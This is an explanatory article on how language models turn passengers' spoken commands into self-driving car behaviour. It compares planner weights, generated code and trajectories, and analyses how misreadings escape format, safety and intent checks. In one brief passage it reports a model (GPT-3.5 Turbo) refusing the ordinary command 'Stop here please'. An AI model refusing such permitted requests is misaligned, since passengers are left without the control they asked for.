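# Planner parameters, generated code or trajectories: what a language model should output when a passenger tells a car how to drive

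## From spoken command to vehicle motion, and where a misreading can be caught

Some experimental self-driving cars take spoken instructions from passengers. When a passenger says "slow down a bit" or "take the next left", a large language model, which is a neural network trained on huge quantities of text, turns the words into something the driving software can use. A simpler voice system can react to keywords, so that "accelerate" speeds the car up and "left" moves it over, but people don't talk in keywords. A language model can make a reasonable guess at what a passenger wants even from a sentence like "I'm really in a hurry now", which contains neither a speed nor a direction.

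The language model then passes its guess about what the passenger meant to the rest of the car as a few numbers that adjust existing software, a short program, or the path itself. The form it uses, called the output interface, largely determines how much of a misunderstanding anyone can notice before the car acts on it.

### One command, from microphone to wheels

*LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes Talk2Drive, a system that ran on a real 2019 Lexus. The passenger says, for instance, "Could you drive more conservatively?" OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, turns the speech into text. Other software adds a short description of the situation: the car ahead is doing 38 km/h, this car is doing 40, the limit is 60, and the weather is sunny. The system sends the text and the description to GPT-4 over the mobile network, along with a record of the passenger's earlier commands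 and complaints.

GPT-4 returns a line or two of reasoning and a message for the car. The sample message in the paper sets a velocity of 40, a look-ahead distance of 12 and a look-ahead ratio of 2.0. The look-ahead distance is how far down its path the car aims when it steers. An onboard computer passes the message to Autoware, an open-source driving system, which follows the path with the new settings. A drive-by-wire system then operates the steering, throttle and brakes electronically.

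GPT-4 took roughly 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 to 25 metres. Cui and colleagues therefore leave emergency braking and collision avoidance to the fast onboard controllers and let the language model change only settings.

A misreading can start with speech recognition. *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that misheard words can shift an instruction away from what the passenger meant without the passenger knowing. The language model can also misinterpret the instruction, and *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) lists ambiguous wording, incomplete requests and the model's own faulty reasoning as causes.

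One of the better figures for how often a language model misreads a request comes from a related problem. In *Talk to Me, Jarvis*, Henel, Werner and colleagues (2026) built a voice assistant for the engineer who supervises an autonomous racecar. Their small language model sorts each request into one of 17 classes. It misclassified eight of 337 test requests, an accuracy of 97.63%, with an average delay of 1.39 seconds. But the test requests were text, many of them paraphrases generated by GPT-4, so the figure excludes mishearing. Henel and colleagues also warn that the samples may not cover hesitations and half-finished sentences. A passenger's requests are harder to interpret than the engineer's because they aren't limited to a short menu.

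### What the language model hands over

Most of these designs rely on a motion planner, the software that works out where the car should go over the next few seconds given the road, the other traffic and what the car can physically do. Many planners choose a path by minimising a cost function, a weighted sum of penalties for things such as drifting from the lane centre, missing the target speed, steering harshly or risking a collision. The weights set the driving style. For example, a heavier penalty on missing the target speed makes the car hold that speed more closely.

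Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h and the passenger says "slow down a little". One option is for the language model to output planner parameters, which are numbers that change how the existing planner behaves:

`target_speed: 50 → 40`

Another is to write a language model program, a short piece of code that calls driving functions from a fixed set, as in LaMPilot, a framework for simulated driving:

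```
def slow_down():
    drive_in_lane(speed=40)
```

Or the model can output the trajectory, a timed sequence of future positions called waypoints. Here they are in metres ahead and metres to the side, one every half second:

`(6.8, 0.0) (13.3, 0.0) (19.5, 0.0) (25.4, 0.0)`

The gaps between waypoints shrink from 6.8 metres to 5.9 as the car slows, but a reader has to subtract successive positions to see this.

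A trajectory usually comes from a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes camera images and text and outputs motion, often with written reasoning. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design, in which a large vision-language model combines the images and text, and a smaller component turns the result into waypoints, as in LMDrive, or directly into steering, throttle and brake values.

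Real systems do not always fit neatly into one category. Cui and colleagues class Talk2Drive's output as code because GPT-4 writes a command for the car's computer to run, but the sample command only adjusts a few numbers. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the language model writes a script that schedules several motion planners, which then produce the trajectories. Other systems put a manoeuvre label such as "change lane left" between the command and the path. For catching a mistake, the form that matters is that of the language model's direct output, because the rest of the car works from that output rather than from the passenger's words.

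### Misread is not the same as unsafe

A command is misread when the model's output does not match what the passenger meant, whether or not the result is dangerous. If a passenger says "turn left" and the car turns right, that is a misreading even if the car follows every traffic rule and hits nothing.

A monitor that checks only for collisions can miss a car that ignores its passenger's instructions. Cui and colleagues tested several drivers on LaMPilot-Bench, a set of simulated driving tasks that each come with a written instruction, such as to change lane or reach a certain speed. Two conventional rule-based drivers that don't use the instruction never collided, but they completed only 20.4% and 15.3% of the tasks, presumably those where carrying on sensibly happened to satisfy the instruction. A human at a keyboard also had no collisions and completed 98%. GPT-4, writing code without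 worked examples, completed 72.4% and collided in 4.1% of runs. The rule-based drivers' failures may not all come from ignoring the instruction, because a driver can also fail a task by running out of time.

Conversely, "Drive as fast as you can" is easy to read correctly, but obeying it to the letter could be reckless. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a driving agent that asks its decision model two separate questions when the passenger speaks: whether the command explicitly calls for a collision, harm to people or a traffic violation, and which manoeuvre the passenger wants.

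A misread command can be dangerous. Ismail (2026) reports in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* that a driver in China, on a highway at night, asked a Lynk & Co Z20 to turn off its reading lights. The car turned off its headlights instead and soon afterwards hit a barrier. This was a cabin command rather than a driving command, but the failure is the same. The company changed the system so that only the manual switch can turn the headlights off. When owners of other electric cars tested theirs, most of the cars refused a specific request to switch off the headlights, but some models accepted a vague request about "all" the lights.

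### Three checks, and what each one needs

A format check tests whether the output is well formed and within allowed ranges. It is quick, takes little computation, and needs only the output and a specification. For example, it can check that the speed field holds a number between 0 and 130, or that the program calls only functions that exist.

A safety check requires much more information. It tests whether the resulting motion avoids collisions, stays on the road and obeys physical limits, so it needs the motion (or a prediction of it), a map, the positions and likely movements of other road users, and a model of how the car handles. Engineers have worked on these difficult problems for decades, with or without language models.

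An intent check tests whether the output matches what the passenger asked for. It needs the output and some statement of the request.

Talk2Drive runs two tests on each message before the car acts on it. The first rejects malformed messages. The second, which falls between a format check and a safety check, blocks unsuitable values, such as a target speed above the limit or a move to the left when the car is already in the leftmost lane. Neither test compares the message with the request. In the paper's samples, for example, the passenger asks for more conservative driving, the reasoning concludes that the car should slow down, and the message sets the velocity to 40, but the car is already doing 40 km/h. The paper presents these samples as separate illustrations, not as the log of one ride, and the message carries no unit, so they don't prove a real failure. But if they did occur together,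 the message would pass both tests and the car would continue at the same speed.

### Why the intent check is the hard one

A safety check can use sensor data to catch errors, as when radar shows that the software has misjudged the distance to the car in front. But no sensor measures what the passenger meant. The only record is the passenger's words, and a check for misreadings will normally get those from the same microphone and transcript as the language model did. If the speech recogniser wrote "right" when the passenger said "left", an output that matches the transcript will pass the check. A second language model could reread the transcript, but it may well resolve an ambiguous phrase the same way as the first.

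The words also leave a lot out. *Vision and Language* gives the examples of "right here" and "over there", which are clear to somebody in the car who can see where the speaker is looking but unclear to a model that has only the text. "More conservatively" doesn't correspond to one exact number of kilometres per hour, so somebody has to choose a tolerance for the intent check.

Researchers can get around part of this problem in an experiment by having people label the intent of each command in advance, but a car on the road has no such labels. Cui and colleagues used expert labels to test a second system, in which a smaller onboard model outputs settings for the steering and speed controllers. A setting earned full marks if it fell within the range expected for the driving style the command called for. In the acceleration tests, the model scored 96.3 out of 100, and a baseline with preset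 controller settings scored 92.0. Since the preset settings came that close, the tolerance was probably generous, and the score is weak evidence that the car followed the command.

Checking only that the output changes with the passenger's words can miss a misreading, because the trajectory may change in the wrong direction. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that passenger instructions measurably change the trajectory a driving model produces, and that phrasing and clarity affect the result. But Trivedi and Greer (2026), in *doPlan*, tested four driving models that accept language and found that sensitivity to the passenger's words did not reliably produce behaviour in the requested direction.

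That leaves the passenger, who alone knows what the command meant. Some designs use a readback, a restatement of the planned change that the passenger must confirm before it takes effect, as in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026). Without such a check, the passenger learns of a misreading from the car's motion, when the car is already doing the wrong thing. In the Talk2Drive trials, seven people gave commands and took over the driving whenever the car's behaviour dissatisfied them. On the highway, the takeover rate ranged from 0.07 to 0.31, depending on how directly they had phrased the command, compared with 0.33 to 0.77 for a keyword system. Some of those takeovers must reflect taste rather than misreading.

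### What the usual test scores leave out

Published results for driving models come from open-loop or closed-loop testing. In an open-loop test, researchers compare the model's trajectory with one recorded from a human driver in the same scene, and the model's output does not control the car. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each output changes the next scene. An open-loop test can reveal a path that heads right instead of left, but not whether the model would correct itself a second later or whether another part of the system would intervene.

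Neither method measures whether the car did what the passenger meant unless the scoring includes the instruction. Hu and colleagues note that two current benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, assess safety and comfort but do not capture instruction-following errors. A model can therefore score well on them without following the passenger's instructions.

Anyone choosing an output interface therefore has to consider which misreadings can be noticed before the car moves, who or what can notice them, and what drawbacks the checks have. The usual scores don't measure this. The check may fall to a monitoring program or to the passenger, and the two can read very different things. Checks can delay the car's response, demand the passenger's attention, and raise false alarms that hold up commands the model had read correctly. A request for a gentler ride can wait for another check, but "turn left here"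 is useless once the car has passed the junction.

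## Planner parameters: how words become weights and limits, and what the numbers reveal

Letting a language model set only planner parameters is cautious in one respect, because even if the model badly misreads the passenger, the planner still draws the path and keeps its map and view of the traffic. The model's output, six weights and a speed, fits on one line but is harder to check than its length suggests.

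The system by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues is a good example because they publish the formula, the language model's scores and the resulting motion, so anyone can redo the calculations. They tested it in simulation on scenes from the nuPlan driving dataset, using GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

### From a sentence to six weights

The planner uses a method called Model Predictive Path Integral control, or MPPI, which works by trial and error. Every 100 milliseconds it takes its current plan and adds random changes to the steering and acceleration, which gives it a large batch of candidate plans. It simulates where each candidate would take the car, works out a cost for each, and averages them so that cheap candidates count for more:

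`share of a candidate ∝ exp(−(its cost − lowest cost) / β)`

Here β is a fixed constant. A candidate whose cost is β above the lowest counts about a third as much as the lowest-cost candidate, and one whose cost is 5β above it hardly counts. The car carries out the first step of the averaged plan, and then the planner starts again.

The cost of a candidate is a weighted sum, which in simplified form looks like this:

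```
cost = w_lane  × distance from the reference path
     + w_speed × deviation from the reference speed
     + w_angle × steering angle
     + w_accel × acceleration or braking
     + w_rate  × how fast the steering changes
     + w_soft  × probability of a collision
     + w_hard  × (1 if that probability is above a threshold, otherwise 0)
```

GPT-4o-mini can change the first six weights and the reference speed, but not the last weight, which is very large. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues set the threshold at a collision probability of 5% and intend the soft penalty for candidates below it. A misread command can therefore change how heavily the planner penalizes a small risk, but it isn't supposed to be able to make the penalty for a likely collision small.

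The model doesn't write the weights themselves. It gives each of the six terms a whole-number score from 1 to 10, because language models handle small integers more reliably than long decimals. The prompt explains each term in a sentence and adds some rules of thumb, for instance that strong acceleration calls for more speed tracking and a lower acceleration penalty. The model first restates what the passenger wants, then gives all six scores and the reference speed, and finally describes the change in everyday language so that the passenger can confirm it. Ordinary code turns the scores into weights:

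`weight = nominal value × score ÷ mean of the six scores`

The nominal values are the engineers' hand-tuned settings. Dividing by the mean keeps the total cost at roughly the same size. Without that step, a model that doubled every score would double the cost differences between candidates while β stayed the same. The planner would then favor lower-cost candidates much more strongly, even though the balance between the terms hadn't changed.

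A score matters only relative to the others, so six scores of 3 and six scores of 8 produce exactly the same driving. If a passenger asks for more care and the model raises every score, including the one for speed, the driving changes little.

Whoever writes the format check has to decide which range of scores to accept, because the paper's text gives 1 to 10 but the prompt allows 0 to 10. A collision score of 0 would switch off the soft penalty, and six scores of 0 would make the formula divide by zero.

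### A bigger collision weight on the more hurried car

Two of the published requests show how easily a reader can go wrong. For "I'm feeling dizzy" the scores have a mean of 5.83, and for "We are very late, please be quick" the mean is 4.33. Applying the formula gives these weights:

| Term | Nominal value | "Dizzy": score | "Dizzy": weight | "Very late": score | "Very late": weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
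| Speed tracking | 2.2 | 5 | 1.89 | 9 | 4.57 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Steering rate | 0.1 | 7 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Steering angle | 2.0 | 6 | 2.06 | 3 | 1.38 |
| Lane keeping | 300 | 5 | 257.1 | 4 | 276.9 |
| Collision risk (soft) | 100 | 5 | 85.7 | 5 | 115.4 |

The model scored collision risk 5 both times, but the collision weight is 85.7 for the dizzy passenger and 115.4 for the one in a hurry. Someone who looked only at the collision weight would conclude that the car drives more carefully for the passenger in a hurry.

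The planner's behavior depends on the ratios between the weights. The collision weight is 45.5 times the speed weight for the dizzy passenger and only 25.3 times for the late one, so the hurried car will accept more risk to hold its speed, as one would expect. But the collision weight is 143 times the acceleration weight for the dizzy passenger and 500 times for the late one. The hurried car is therefore also more willing to brake hard to avoid a risk, because the model set a low penalty on hard braking. No single number in the output shows whether the car has become more careful overall.

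The speed weight also has to be read together with the reference speed, which was 10 metres per second (36 km/h) for the dizzy passenger and 20 (72 km/h) for the late one. The speed penalty depends on how far the car is from that target. In slow traffic, doubling the target makes the shortfall much larger, and the weight then multiplies this larger shortfall.

A request can also have more than one correct set of numbers. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues told the model "I am running super late, be super fast" and then "Keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic". The reference speed was 15 metres per second when the second sentence was given as a new request, and 12 when it was given as a correction to the model's first proposal. Both speeds are reasonable interpretations of the same two sentences, so an intent check can't simply compare the output with a stored answer.

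### What the car did with the weights

The scores do at least move in sensible directions. The dizzy passenger gets higher penalties on acceleration and steering, and the late passenger gets lower ones. Whether the ride changed to match is a separate matter. These are the averages from the simulated merge into a neighbouring lane:

| Request | Acceleration (m/s²) | Steering rate (rad/s) | Speed (m/s) |
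|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 0.25 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally." | 0.22 | 0.62 | 3.50 |
| "Be conservative." | 0.28 | 0.71 | 3.14 |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 0.28 | 0.85 | 3.52 |

The dizzy passenger got a slower ride than the recovered one, but with slightly more acceleration and more steering. "Be conservative" produced the same average acceleration as "We are very late". Martinez-Baselga and colleagues summarise these results as showing that comfort-oriented requests lead to lower acceleration and steering rates. That is true if you compare the dizzy passenger with the very late one, but not if you compare the dizzy passenger with normal driving, which is the comparison a dizzy passenger would care about.

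I wouldn't be fair to the system to treat this as proof that it fails.

The differences are only a few hundredths, and the planner works by random sampling. The table covers a single merging scene, with one figure per request and no measure of spread. The surrounding traffic also determined much of the motion. A car that hangs back may have to fit into a different gap, which could require more corrections. Still, the result means a monitor can't infer a smoother ride from a higher smoothness weight.

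A wrong reference speed can also be hard to notice from the car's motion. The reference speed doubled between the dizzy request and the very late one, but the actual speed rose by only 0.19 metres per second because the car was stuck in the same slow traffic both times. If the model had misread a request and set 72 km/h by mistake, the passenger would have noticed almost nothing during this merge. The mistake would become noticeable only once the road cleared, perhaps several minutes after the command.

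### A collision with ordinary-looking weights

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also let the model set the weights from a description of the scene, without any request from a passenger. They tested this on a harder merge, from a ramp, where another vehicle would not make room. One description included an instruction to put safety before progress. With the resulting weights, the car yielded properly but was slow to regain speed. The other description wrongly placed the car in the lane already, with a clear way ahead and no immediate risk of collision. The car was still on the ramp, and with these weights it drove into the other vehicle.

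The researchers' explanation is that the description ruled out a collision risk, so the resulting cost function didn't prioritise avoiding one. This would have been hard to predict from the scores, which were 7 for speed, 3 for acceleration and 5 for everything else. Their mean was exactly 5, so the collision weight came out at 100, the engineers' nominal value. The recovered passenger's "drive normally" had produced the same reference speed and the same scores, except that the acceleration penalty scored 5 instead of 3. Nobody tried the "drive normally" weights on the ramp, so they might have led to a collision there too.

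The large fixed penalty was in place during this run but did not prevent the collision, so even a very high cost is weaker than a ban. The paper doesn't explain why the penalty failed. The planner may have mispredicted the other vehicle, in which case the penalty came too late. The penalty may also have cancelled out, because the averaging formula counts only how much each candidate's cost exceeds the lowest one. Once every candidate is above the 5% threshold, they all receive the same penalty and the differences between them don't change.

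When the researchers used the cautious weights on the ramp and the faster ones after the merge, the car completed the manoeuvre safely. Neither set was wrong in itself, so a check could not have found a fault from the numbers alone. It would also have needed data on whether the car had merged.

### Named settings with a minimum and a maximum

Earlier systems gave the language model different controls. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues mention ChatMPC, which tunes a mobile robot's controller, as a precursor. In *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 picks cost weights from a prepared pool, including the weight on keeping a safe distance. It also marks each of the other vehicles 1 if it matters or 0 if it doesn't, and the planner receives zeros in place of the data for any vehicle marked 0. Both values are valid, so a format check would accept a 0 for a car about to pull out, and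 so would a safety check that used the same filtered data. If a parameter interface includes a switch like this, the safety check needs its own unfiltered traffic data.

In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote the permitted range of each planner parameter into the interface. A small language model on board a 1:10-scale racing car may set eleven named parameters, each with a minimum, a maximum and a default. Five are cost weights and six are limits. For example, the maximum speed can be anywhere from −1 to 10 metres per second and defaults to 5. In the prompt, the researchers instruct the model, in capitals, to use the exact names and not to invent new ones.

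A list like this makes the format check easy to write, but the published material shows why someone should still test it. The speed-tracking weight is listed with a maximum of 2 and a default of 10, presumably because the two numbers were swapped. A check that used these values would reject the default. In a sample answer to "Reverse the car!", the model also returns five names that aren't on the list, such as `boundary_inflation`. The sample may come from a different version of the controller, but a check on names would catch the mismatch.

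Settings that are each within their allowed range can still conflict. The model can set a minimum speed of 4 and a maximum of 2, for example, and no car can satisfy both. The model can also change settings that a designer might prefer to lock. The safety margin at the edge of the track is 0.45 by default, and the model can set it to 0. Baumann and colleagues rely on the controller to keep the car within its constraints, and it may well do so, but the language model helps set those constraints. The newer system's fixed collision penalty is the better design in this respect, even though it failed on the ramp.

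Baumann and colleagues tested the settings in a simulator with four instructions and measured how far the car's behaviour was from what each one asked for, compared with the default settings. The on-board model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, cut the error by 46.8% on average:

| Instruction | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Keep as far from the walls as possible | 33.4% lower |
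| Follow a reference speed of 1.25 m/s | 85.8% lower |
| Drive in reverse at 1 m/s | 71.3% lower |
| "Reduce jerkyness!" | 3.3% higher |

The average slightly overstates how well the system works, because the default car drives forwards and almost any backward motion counts as a large improvement on the reversing test. The instructions that contain a number worked best, and the request for a smoother ride didn't work at all. The researchers warn that the simulation isn't deterministic, so 3.3% may be noise, but it is still no improvement. The smoothness result resembles that of the dizzy passenger's ride above, which used a different vehicle and controller. In both of these small studies, a model readily produced settings for a "smoother" ride, but they didn't make the ride any smoother.

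The same results show that a model can make large errors even when it chooses only from a list of permitted settings. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, used the same list without fine-tuning and without the driving hints that the researchers normally add to the prompt. When asked for a smoother ride, it made the ride rougher, with an acceleration error of 11.8, nearly eight times the 1.5 of the default settings.

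The system also checks intent after the car has moved. A separate stage gives the language model two seconds of data, such as speed and distance to the walls, and asks whether the car is doing what the human wants. If it isn't, this stage writes a correction and the model chooses new settings. On 1,600 pairs of a driving state and a command, the compressed Qwen model judged correctly 87.02% of the time, and GPT-4o, running in the cloud with the same kind of hints, 92.48%. For the reversing command, the on-board model scored 80.21%. The researchers' own script labelled those pairs by whether the speed was negative, so one line of ordinary code applying the same test would have scored 100%. When a command has a plain numerical meaning, it makes little sense to have a language model do the comparison.

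Ordinary code also has trouble with less literal commands. In one test on the physical car, the instruction was "Drive normally!" and the model set the speed limits to between −2 and −1, which were in range but made the car reverse. This was the right thing to do because the front of the car was against a wall, but a simple intent check would surely have flagged it as a misreading of the command.

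The compressed Qwen model took an average of 5.52 seconds per answer on the car's small onboard computer, down from 30.48 seconds before compression. A correction takes two answers, one from each stage. Meanwhile, the controller keeps running at its normal rate with the old settings.

### Talk2Drive: parameters inside a command line

Talk2Drive, the Lexus system from the previous section, applied this idea to a full-size car in 2023, but descriptions of its output differ. The first version of the work, *Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023), calls the output executable code and reports that all of it ran successfully. The final version, *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023), calls it a language model program, and a later survey by the same group (Cui and colleagues) lists it as code plus natural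 language. But Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows* explains that the language models "didn't drive an AV" and only assisted its existing features.

The sample output in the final version settles most of this. One command engages the vehicle and another sets the three numbers already described, so the output is planner parameters in the form of code. The code has no loops or conditions, and the commands don't describe a manoeuvre.

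If the car's computer runs the model's text as a command, the format check has to cover the whole text, because a bad output could be any command the computer accepts. A designer who needs only three numbers should ask the model for just those and have the computer discard any other text, which limits the worst possible output to three bad numbers.

The public version of the software works differently again, in that the model selects a ready-made script, such as `stop` or `lane_change_left`. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) reran this version on a laptop with four language models and 30 spoken commands. For "You drive too aggressively", all four models selected `speed_adjust`. That is presumably right, but the name doesn't show whether the speed goes up or down, so anybody inspecting the choice has to open the script and find the number.

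Some of the failures in that test would pass any check that the output is valid. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the speech recogniser returned empty text for the command "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model selected a lane change to the left. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused "Stop here please". A format check would catch that refusal, but the car still would not have stopped. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 103 seconds to answer. Feakins and colleagues present these cases as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. They also report that the models agreed with a keyword system on 57% to 70% of the commands, but that system isn't a standard of correctness, since it answers "Please speed up" with a lane change.

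The original field trials remain useful mainly as evidence that people will tolerate this kind of control. The drivers didn't know whether they had Talk2Drive or the keyword system. At the intersection, they took over in 11% to 29% of trials with Talk2Drive and in 33% to 71% with keywords, depending on how directly they phrased the command. In the car park, they never took over after the more direct commands. On average, Cui and colleagues report 75.9% fewer takeovers in the final version of their paper, compared with 80.3% fewer in the first.

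Adding a memory of each driver's earlier feedback reduced the takeover rate further, from between 14% and 29% to between 7% and 18% for three drivers in the car park. If a driver had complained after a trip that the car was "a little bit too fast", the next prompt included the complaint. This is a sensible way to learn what one person means by "hurry up", but it can correct a misinterpretation only after the person has experienced it on a trip.

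### What a range check catches, and what it can't

Range limits catch absurd outputs, such as a target speed of 400, a negative weight, a missing field or an invented parameter name. They can also catch a minimum above its maximum, if someone adds a rule for it. They limit the harm from a misread command, since it can't set a speed above the highest one allowed.

Range checks don't catch a reasonable value that changes the speed in the wrong direction. If a passenger asks a car doing 50 to slow down and the model sets the target speed to 60 on a road with a limit of 60, the new value passes. A slightly better check compares the new settings with the old ones and requires the target speed to fall after "slow down". That would catch this mistake, but not an error of amount, such as taking "slow down by five" to mean "slow down to five". It also requires a separate system to interpret the request,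 at least well enough to classify it as "faster", "slower" or neither.

A direction check works much better on physical quantities than on cost weights. A target speed or an acceleration limit has a unit and a plain meaning. If the passenger has asked for a gentler ride and the acceleration limit hasn't come down, a program can flag it and a person can understand why. Weights have meaning only as ratios, those ratios can conflict, and even a change in the right direction may not make the ride feel gentler. A designer who wants checkable output should let the language model set physical quantities where possible and leave the weights to the engineers.

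Parameters can't express some commands at all. None of the six weights in the system by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues can make the car turn left at the next junction. The planner follows a reference path that comes from elsewhere, and the passenger's words change only how it follows that path. A reference speed of zero would stop the car, but not at a place the passenger chose, such as the second entrance or behind the white van.

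The model can still produce an output for a request of this kind, because the prompt requires all six scores every time and has no field for "this can't be done". It may answer "take the next left" with a small, valid but irrelevant change to the steering penalties. The format check would accept the change, and the car would drive safely but miss the turning. Adding a field that lets the model decline would help if the model used it. The passenger's request to "overtake the lorry, then come back into this lane" would still be impossible to express, because a set of weights can't specify the order of the two manoeuvres.

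## Generated code: how a program drives the car and how it can be inspected

A program can express "overtake the lorry, then come back into this lane" because it can put manoeuvres in order and attach conditions to each, such as waiting for a gap or abandoning the overtake if there is no lane to move into. A person or checking software can read the program before the car acts. But the program also covers situations that haven't arisen yet, and some of its faults show only when the reader works through them.

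The idea comes from robotics, where a system called Code as Policies used a language model to write short programs out of a robot's perception and control functions. *LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2023; presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024) applied it to passengers' commands in a simulated car. In LangProp, a closely related system that Cui and colleagues include in their review, GPT-3.5 writes driving code, and imitation and reinforcement learning improve it in the CARLA simulator. LangProp's code is a general driving policy, whereas a LaMPilot program carries out one request.

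### What the model reads and what it writes

A LaMPilot prompt contains the documentation of the driving functions, the passenger's instruction and a text description of the scene. The description might include the car's speed, the number of lanes, and the distance and speed of the vehicle in front. Ordinary code generates it from the simulator's own data, so it contains no camera errors such as misjudged distances. The model outputs numbered reasoning steps and then a Python program.

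The program can call four kinds of functions. Ego functions report the state of the passenger's own car, and perception functions find lanes and other vehicles. Navigation functions plan a route to a destination. Control functions change what the car does, for example by setting a target lane or a target speed. Engineers wrote all of these with conventional planning and control methods, so the model only chooses which ones to call, in what order and with what values.

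The language model writes programs instead of steering the car itself. These programs contain the line `yield autopilot()`. In Python, `yield` pauses a function and passes a value to the code running it, in this case the autopilot's next action. The driving system carries out that action and then resumes the program, which can check the traffic again and decide what to do next. Twenty lines of code can therefore react to other cars for a minute or more after a single answer from a slow language model.

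LaMPilot runs the program with Python's `exec`, which executes text as code. It gives `exec` one dictionary holding the driving functions and a second, empty one to receive the finished program. Unless an engineer removes them, `exec` also supplies Python's built-in functions, including the ones that open files and import other software. A format check should therefore reject any call to a function that isn't on the list, rather than rely on the first dictionary to block it.

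If the program causes an error while it runs, for example by calling a function that doesn't exist, the car switches to a predefined autopilot mode. The car stays under control but no longer follows the passenger's request. In the published results, Llama 2, working without examples, had the same completion rate, collision rate and average score for keeping clear of other traffic as the better of the two rule-based drivers that ignore the instructions. The most likely explanation is that most of Llama 2's programs failed and the autopilot drove instead.

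This fallback doesn't cover endless loops, because they cause no error. If a program gets stuck in a loop that never reaches a `yield`, the driving system waits indefinitely for an action. A separate timer would be needed to detect this.

### An overtaking program, line by line

Ma and colleagues publish a program that a language model wrote for the instruction "Go around the car in front of you using the right lane." The passenger's car is in the left of two lanes at 31.1 metres per second, about 112 km/h. The car in front is 44.9 metres ahead and moving at the same speed. Here is the program with shorter variable names and messages, and without its comments:

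```
 1  def overtake_using_right_lane():
 2      me = get_ego_vehicle()
 3      right = get_right_lane(me)
 4      other = detect_front_vehicle_in(get_lane_of(me))
 5      if right is None:
 6          say("No right lane.")
 7          return
 8      if other is None:
 9          say("No vehicle ahead.")
10          return
11      while True:
12          if is_safe_enter(right):
13              set_target_lane(right)
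14              break
15          yield autopilot()
16      while True:
17          gap = get_distance_between_vehicles(me, other)
18          if gap < 0:
19              set_target_speed(get_speed_of(other) * 1.5)
20              yield autopilot()
21          else:
22              break
```

Much of this program is good. If the model had confused left and right, a reader could see the mistake on line 3, which would be impossible with any set of cost weights. Lines 5 to 10 let the program decline and tell the passenger why. Line 12 waits until it is safe to change lane.

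The target speed on line 19 is 1.5 times the other car's speed of 31.1 metres per second, which comes to 46.65 metres per second, or about 168 km/h. That figure doesn't appear in the program, so a reader has to find the other car's speed in the scene description and do the multiplication. `set_target_speed` may well cap the speed, in which case the car might never get near 168 km/h, but a reader can't tell because the published prompt leaves out the function documentation.

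The same line also fails if the car in front stops. The program recalculates the target speed at every step, so the target becomes 1.5 times zero and the passenger's car would stop too. It would stay behind the car it was supposed to pass until the other driver moved off.

The waiting loop on lines 11 to 15 has no time limit. If the right lane stays busy for ten minutes, the program waits that long and then changes lane, even though the passenger may have forgotten the request by then. The program also looks up the car in front only once, on line 4. If that car takes an exit during the wait, the program keeps trying to overtake it.

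Line 18 is the hardest to judge. It treats a negative distance as meaning that the other car is still ahead, which is correct only if `get_distance_between_vehicles` returns negative numbers for cars ahead. The scene description gives the distance to the same car as a positive 44.9 metres. If the function also returned positive distances for cars ahead, the second loop would end at once, and the car would move into the right lane without speeding up to overtake. In the original, a comment beside this line states that the other vehicle is still in front, but the model generated the comment along with the code, so it shows only the assumption behind the code. The function's name, `overtake_using_right_lane`, is no better evidence, because changing it would not change the car's path.

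The program also doesn't wait for the lane change to finish. It sets the new lane on line 13 and then moves to line 19, so the car receives its higher target speed while still behind the other car. Whether that matters depends on how the autopilot keeps its distance.

Finally, the program ends as soon as the distance reaches zero, when the two cars may be side by side. No line brings the car back to its original lane or restores its original speed. Many passengers would say that "go around" includes coming back, but the instruction is ambiguous.

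### Which check finds which fault

A program's range check usually has to happen inside the driving function when it is called, because the program's text contains 1.5 and not the computed value, 46.65. A static check examines the text without running it, while a dry run executes the program in a simulator before it runs on the real car. A person can also read the program.

| Fault | Range check | Static check | Dry run | Human reader |
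|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed of 168 km/h | Yes, inside `set_target_speed` | Can flag a speed without a cap | Yes | Yes, after doing the multiplication |
| No limit on waiting | No | Yes | Only if the simulated lane stays busy | Yes |
| Wrong sign in the distance test | No | Only if the convention is written as a rule | Yes | Only with the documentation |
| Target speed of zero behind a stopped car | No, zero is allowed | Unlikely | Only if the simulated car stops | A careful one |
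| Car stays in the right lane | No | Only with a rule that overtaking includes a return | Shows it but can't judge it | Yes, if the reader knows what the passenger wanted |

Static checks suit programs because many useful rules can be checked by reading the code without running it. An engineer can require that every pass through a loop reaches a `yield` and that every loop has a maximum number of steps. No method can determine for every possible program whether it will finish, but the engineer can reject any loop without a counter and ask the model to try again. The overtaking program would fail that test, and adding a counter would take a line or two.

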